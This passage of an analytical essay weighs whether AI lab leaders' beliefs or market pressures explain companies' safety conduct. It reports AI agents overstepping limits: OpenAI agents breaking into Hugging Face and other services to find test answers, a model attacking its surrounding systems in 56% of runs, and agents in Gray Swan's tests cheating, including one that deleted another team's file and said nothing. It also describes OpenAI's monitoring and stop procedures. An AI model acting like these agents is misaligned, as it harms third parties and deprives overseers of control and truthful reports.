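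The worst failure came that winter, when Grok generated more than a million sexualised images, including altered pictures of minors. Former employees said the company had weakened its safety measures, reportedly with Musk's encouragement, according to a summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026). The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested Grok through its app, website and X account, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

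Belief explains xAI's conduct poorly, at least judging by what Musk says about extinction. Competition doesn't explain much of it either. xAI started late and had to catch up, which could account for rushed tests, but its rivals were also under pressure and still published system cards. White's explanation fits better, since Musk has marketed Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its competitors, and some customers want that.

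Explaining a company's conduct by its leader's beliefs can easily become unfalsifiable, because everyone holds many beliefs and an observer who already knows what the company did can usually find one to match. For example, Musk has often said that the way to make AI safe is to make it seek the truth, and that training it to be politically correct is the real danger. Someone who believes this might see most safety filters as part of the problem, and that may describe Musk accurately. But then one would expect xAI to be strict about honesty above all, and it set a lenient limit on dishonesty.

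xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, has improved some of its practices since. xAI (2026) published a new framework in June that looks separately at how easily people can abuse a model, what bad tendencies it has and which dangerous skills, and that draws on the European Union's code of practice. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) the company describes an entirely new set of safeguards and says the model let through only 3.3% of risky requests on its own cybersecurity test. Musk's opinion of AI hadn't obviously changed in the meantime. The law had. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the safety policies they publish, and European rules had tightened as well.

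Grok 4.7 appeared on 21 September, nine days after Musk endorsed a slowdown. The company had built it on a larger base model than its predecessor's and trained it for longer. The training must have been over, or nearly so, before Musk wrote his three-word endorsement, and Amodei was asking for limits that would bind everyone. A leader can want such limits and still develop models quickly until they apply, so the release doesn't show hypocrisy. For the same reason, the endorsement didn't require Musk to change anything, which makes it weak evidence of what he believes.

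### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, and the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, criticized OpenAI for failing to notice its agents' message board, telling Forlini that reading agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

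OpenAI's response disrupted its work more than is usual in the industry, and it was the first time the company had paused development over safety. OpenAI immediately stopped its best models from running code or using tools with internet access inside its research systems, then let each kind of work resume once that work was better protected. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

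The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so watching $100 million worth of model activity costs about $20 million. The company aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the work. The experts Forlini consulted guessed that the computing for the investigation had cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delays probably cost more.

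A company that cared only about profit would have done some of this too. OpenAI had hacked a company that much of the industry does business with, customers were watching, and critics were demanding answers. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, who sat on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, said OpenAI should share "far more details". The full account still hadn't appeared when OpenAI announced its pause more than three weeks later.

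OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the break-in. OpenAI had found signs that Astra could pose a critical cybersecurity danger, and its safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. If Astra was the main reason for the safeguards, OpenAI kept a written promise even though doing so hurt the company, which counts against White. But a California law requiring large developers to follow their published policies was already in force, so breaking the promise could have hurt the company too.

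The pause also counts against the view that competition controls everything, because OpenAI stopped part of its work while its rivals carried on. Anthropic answered that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also observed that neither company was stopping.

The most striking change happened at OpenAI while Altman remained its leader. After the break-in, the company built a test that gives a model very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Neither figure describes everyday behaviour, because OpenAI designed the test around a known fault it had to fix and ran Sol without the safeguards that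 protect its ordinary users. Still, Altman's beliefs about AI can't have changed as much as the models did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes in training, including more careful grading of the models' work.

### Paying for caution when rivals don't

Anthropic, whose leader says the most about danger, once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of its reasoning, which was the competition argument about what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place and others didn't. White could reply that a firm with a lot of money at stake would find that argument convincing whether or not it was sound.

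Nobody outside the company can tell from that decision alone which of them is right. Anthropic's later conduct gives a little more evidence, because its 14-day wait between models and the delay to its next big training run both slow it down while its rivals remain free to go ahead. So OpenAI and Anthropic have each given up weeks of work without waiting for others to do the same, but neither has risked its place at the frontier. Belief may well decide whether a company accepts a delay of a few weeks, but there is no case yet of it deciding anything larger.

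A more surprising example is the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse before releasing the model in October 2026. The Next Web article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

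The model was still very capable at hacking, so leaving material out of its training data may not protect anyone much. But Moonshot was about to publish the weights, and this is one of the few precautions that last after such a release. Someone could train the model in the missing skills, but that takes more effort than training it to stop refusing.

Moonshot's leaders aren't known for predicting human extinction, and laboratories use this kind of score to compete for customers and attention, so neither stated belief nor competition would have led anyone to expect the decision. Commercial caution might explain it, because Moonshot wants companies around the world to use its models, and a reputation for arming hackers could invite bans. Chinese officials may also have had views. Or the people in charge may simply have thought it was wrong to release the stronger version, which they could believe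 without holding any theory about AI and the fate of humanity.

### Safety grades and cheating rates

Single decisions are easy to explain after the fact, so it helps to compare scores across many companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. Anthropic came first, as its leaders' statements would predict, and Mistral came last, which also fits because Mensch doesn't believe in AGI.

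Leaders' stated beliefs are a much worse guide to the middle of the list. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and got a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Their leaders' statements would suggest the opposite, because Musk warns of extinction and Zuckerberg attacks people who do. The institute gives companies credit for what they publish, so a firm that writes good documents can get a better grade than its models warrant.

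The security start-up Gray Swan measures the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone. Gray Swan gives each model 25 such scenarios and repeats each version five times. The scores for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

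| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated | The laboratory's leader on the September call to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Altman backed it |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Amodei wrote it |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | Demis Hassabis backed it |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | Musk backed it |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | Demis Hassabis backed it |

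The last column hardly varies (Axios listed Hassabis among the supporters in December), so it can't explain why the scores vary. Whatever Hassabis believes, he runs the laboratory that made the two Google models, and their scores are 55 points apart. The best and worst models in the table are only 62 points apart, so leaders' beliefs can't explain most of the spread. Part of Google's gap must come from differences between the models themselves, since Flash is a cheaper model from an earlier generation. A third Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

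How much a model cheats still depends partly on which company made it. OpenAI and Anthropic between them made the seven models that cheated least, and differences between companies could account for a little over half of the variance among the five scores above. But companies differ in skill, money and training methods as well as in their leaders' beliefs.

The small gaps at the top of the table matter little, because a model that cheated every time in just one of the 25 scenarios would score 4%. Claude's result could therefore come from a single weakness. Another test ranks the two leading companies in the opposite order. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had each model make 475 attempts at cybersecurity tasks and counted how often it broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 11.4% and 14.1% for three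 OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models were older than the ones Gray Swan ranked highest, so OpenAI may have since overtaken Anthropic, or the two tests may catch different kinds of cheating.

The institute found that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including how they train it to behave well, and not just on how capable it is, according to The Decoder. This is consistent with OpenAI's experience with Astra. Leaders influence this by deciding how much time and money such training gets, but a sincere leader whose staff haven't found the right method will still release a model that cheats.

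Doing well on one kind of safety is also a poor predictor of doing well on another. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 resists malicious users better than any other model it has tested, yet the same model cheats in half of Gray Swan's runs. Both can be true because resisting malicious users involves refusing bad requests, while the cheating occurs when the model carries out good ones. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi, but a Moonshot model still ranked among the worst for cheating. Any ranking of companies by caution therefore has to specify which kind of safety it covers.

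Security failures have happened under leaders with differing views. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026. Meta's involved a setup error by an outside testing company. This pattern seems to support the view that competition makes companies behave alike, but it could equally mean that such failures are hard to prevent.

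### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The comparison so far covers about half a dozen companies, and nobody who openly supports e/acc runs a frontier laboratory. Accelerationist founders such as Verdon and Hotz make products too different from Claude or Grok for a fair comparison. With so few cases, an apparent pattern could easily be chance. If three leaders' beliefs had nothing to do with their companies' conduct, ranking the leaders by belief and the companies by conduct would still give the same order one time in six.

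A change of leader would be more informative, because the staff, customers and models stay the same at first. OpenAI nearly became such a case in November 2023, but Altman was back within days. Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is a partial precedent. He restored many banned accounts, as his talk of free speech had suggested he would, but then suspended several journalists who had reported on him. This is good evidence that a new owner can change a company quickly, but mixed evidence that his stated principles predict what he will change.

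Anyone studying how a new leader affects a company's conduct should compare the company with its rivals over the same period. Suppose a laboratory publishes its system cards 10 days late on average, then 50 days late under a more accelerationist leader. If its rivals' delays grew from 10 days to 30 over the same months, perhaps because models had become harder to test, the new leader accounts for at most 20 of the extra 40 days.

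Another test would be whether a company maintains safety measures that use a known amount of resources, such as OpenAI's monitoring. A leader who fears what his models might do should maintain the 20% after the public has forgotten Hugging Face, even if a competitor takes the lead by devoting less to monitoring. If the monitoring shrinks as soon as a rival pulls ahead, competition is the more likely explanation. A cut after journalists lose interest, with no change in the race, would support White. This test would require OpenAI to keep publishing the figure.

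White's explanation also implies that companies will be more careful where people can see them. Outside evaluators with the access Amodei has proposed could check this by comparing the tests a company publishes with those it runs only for itself, or the safeguards on its products with those on its internal research. A gap between product and internal safeguards came to light at OpenAI in July. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were running inside the company without the safeguards its public products had at the time, which OpenAI says would have prevented the break-in.
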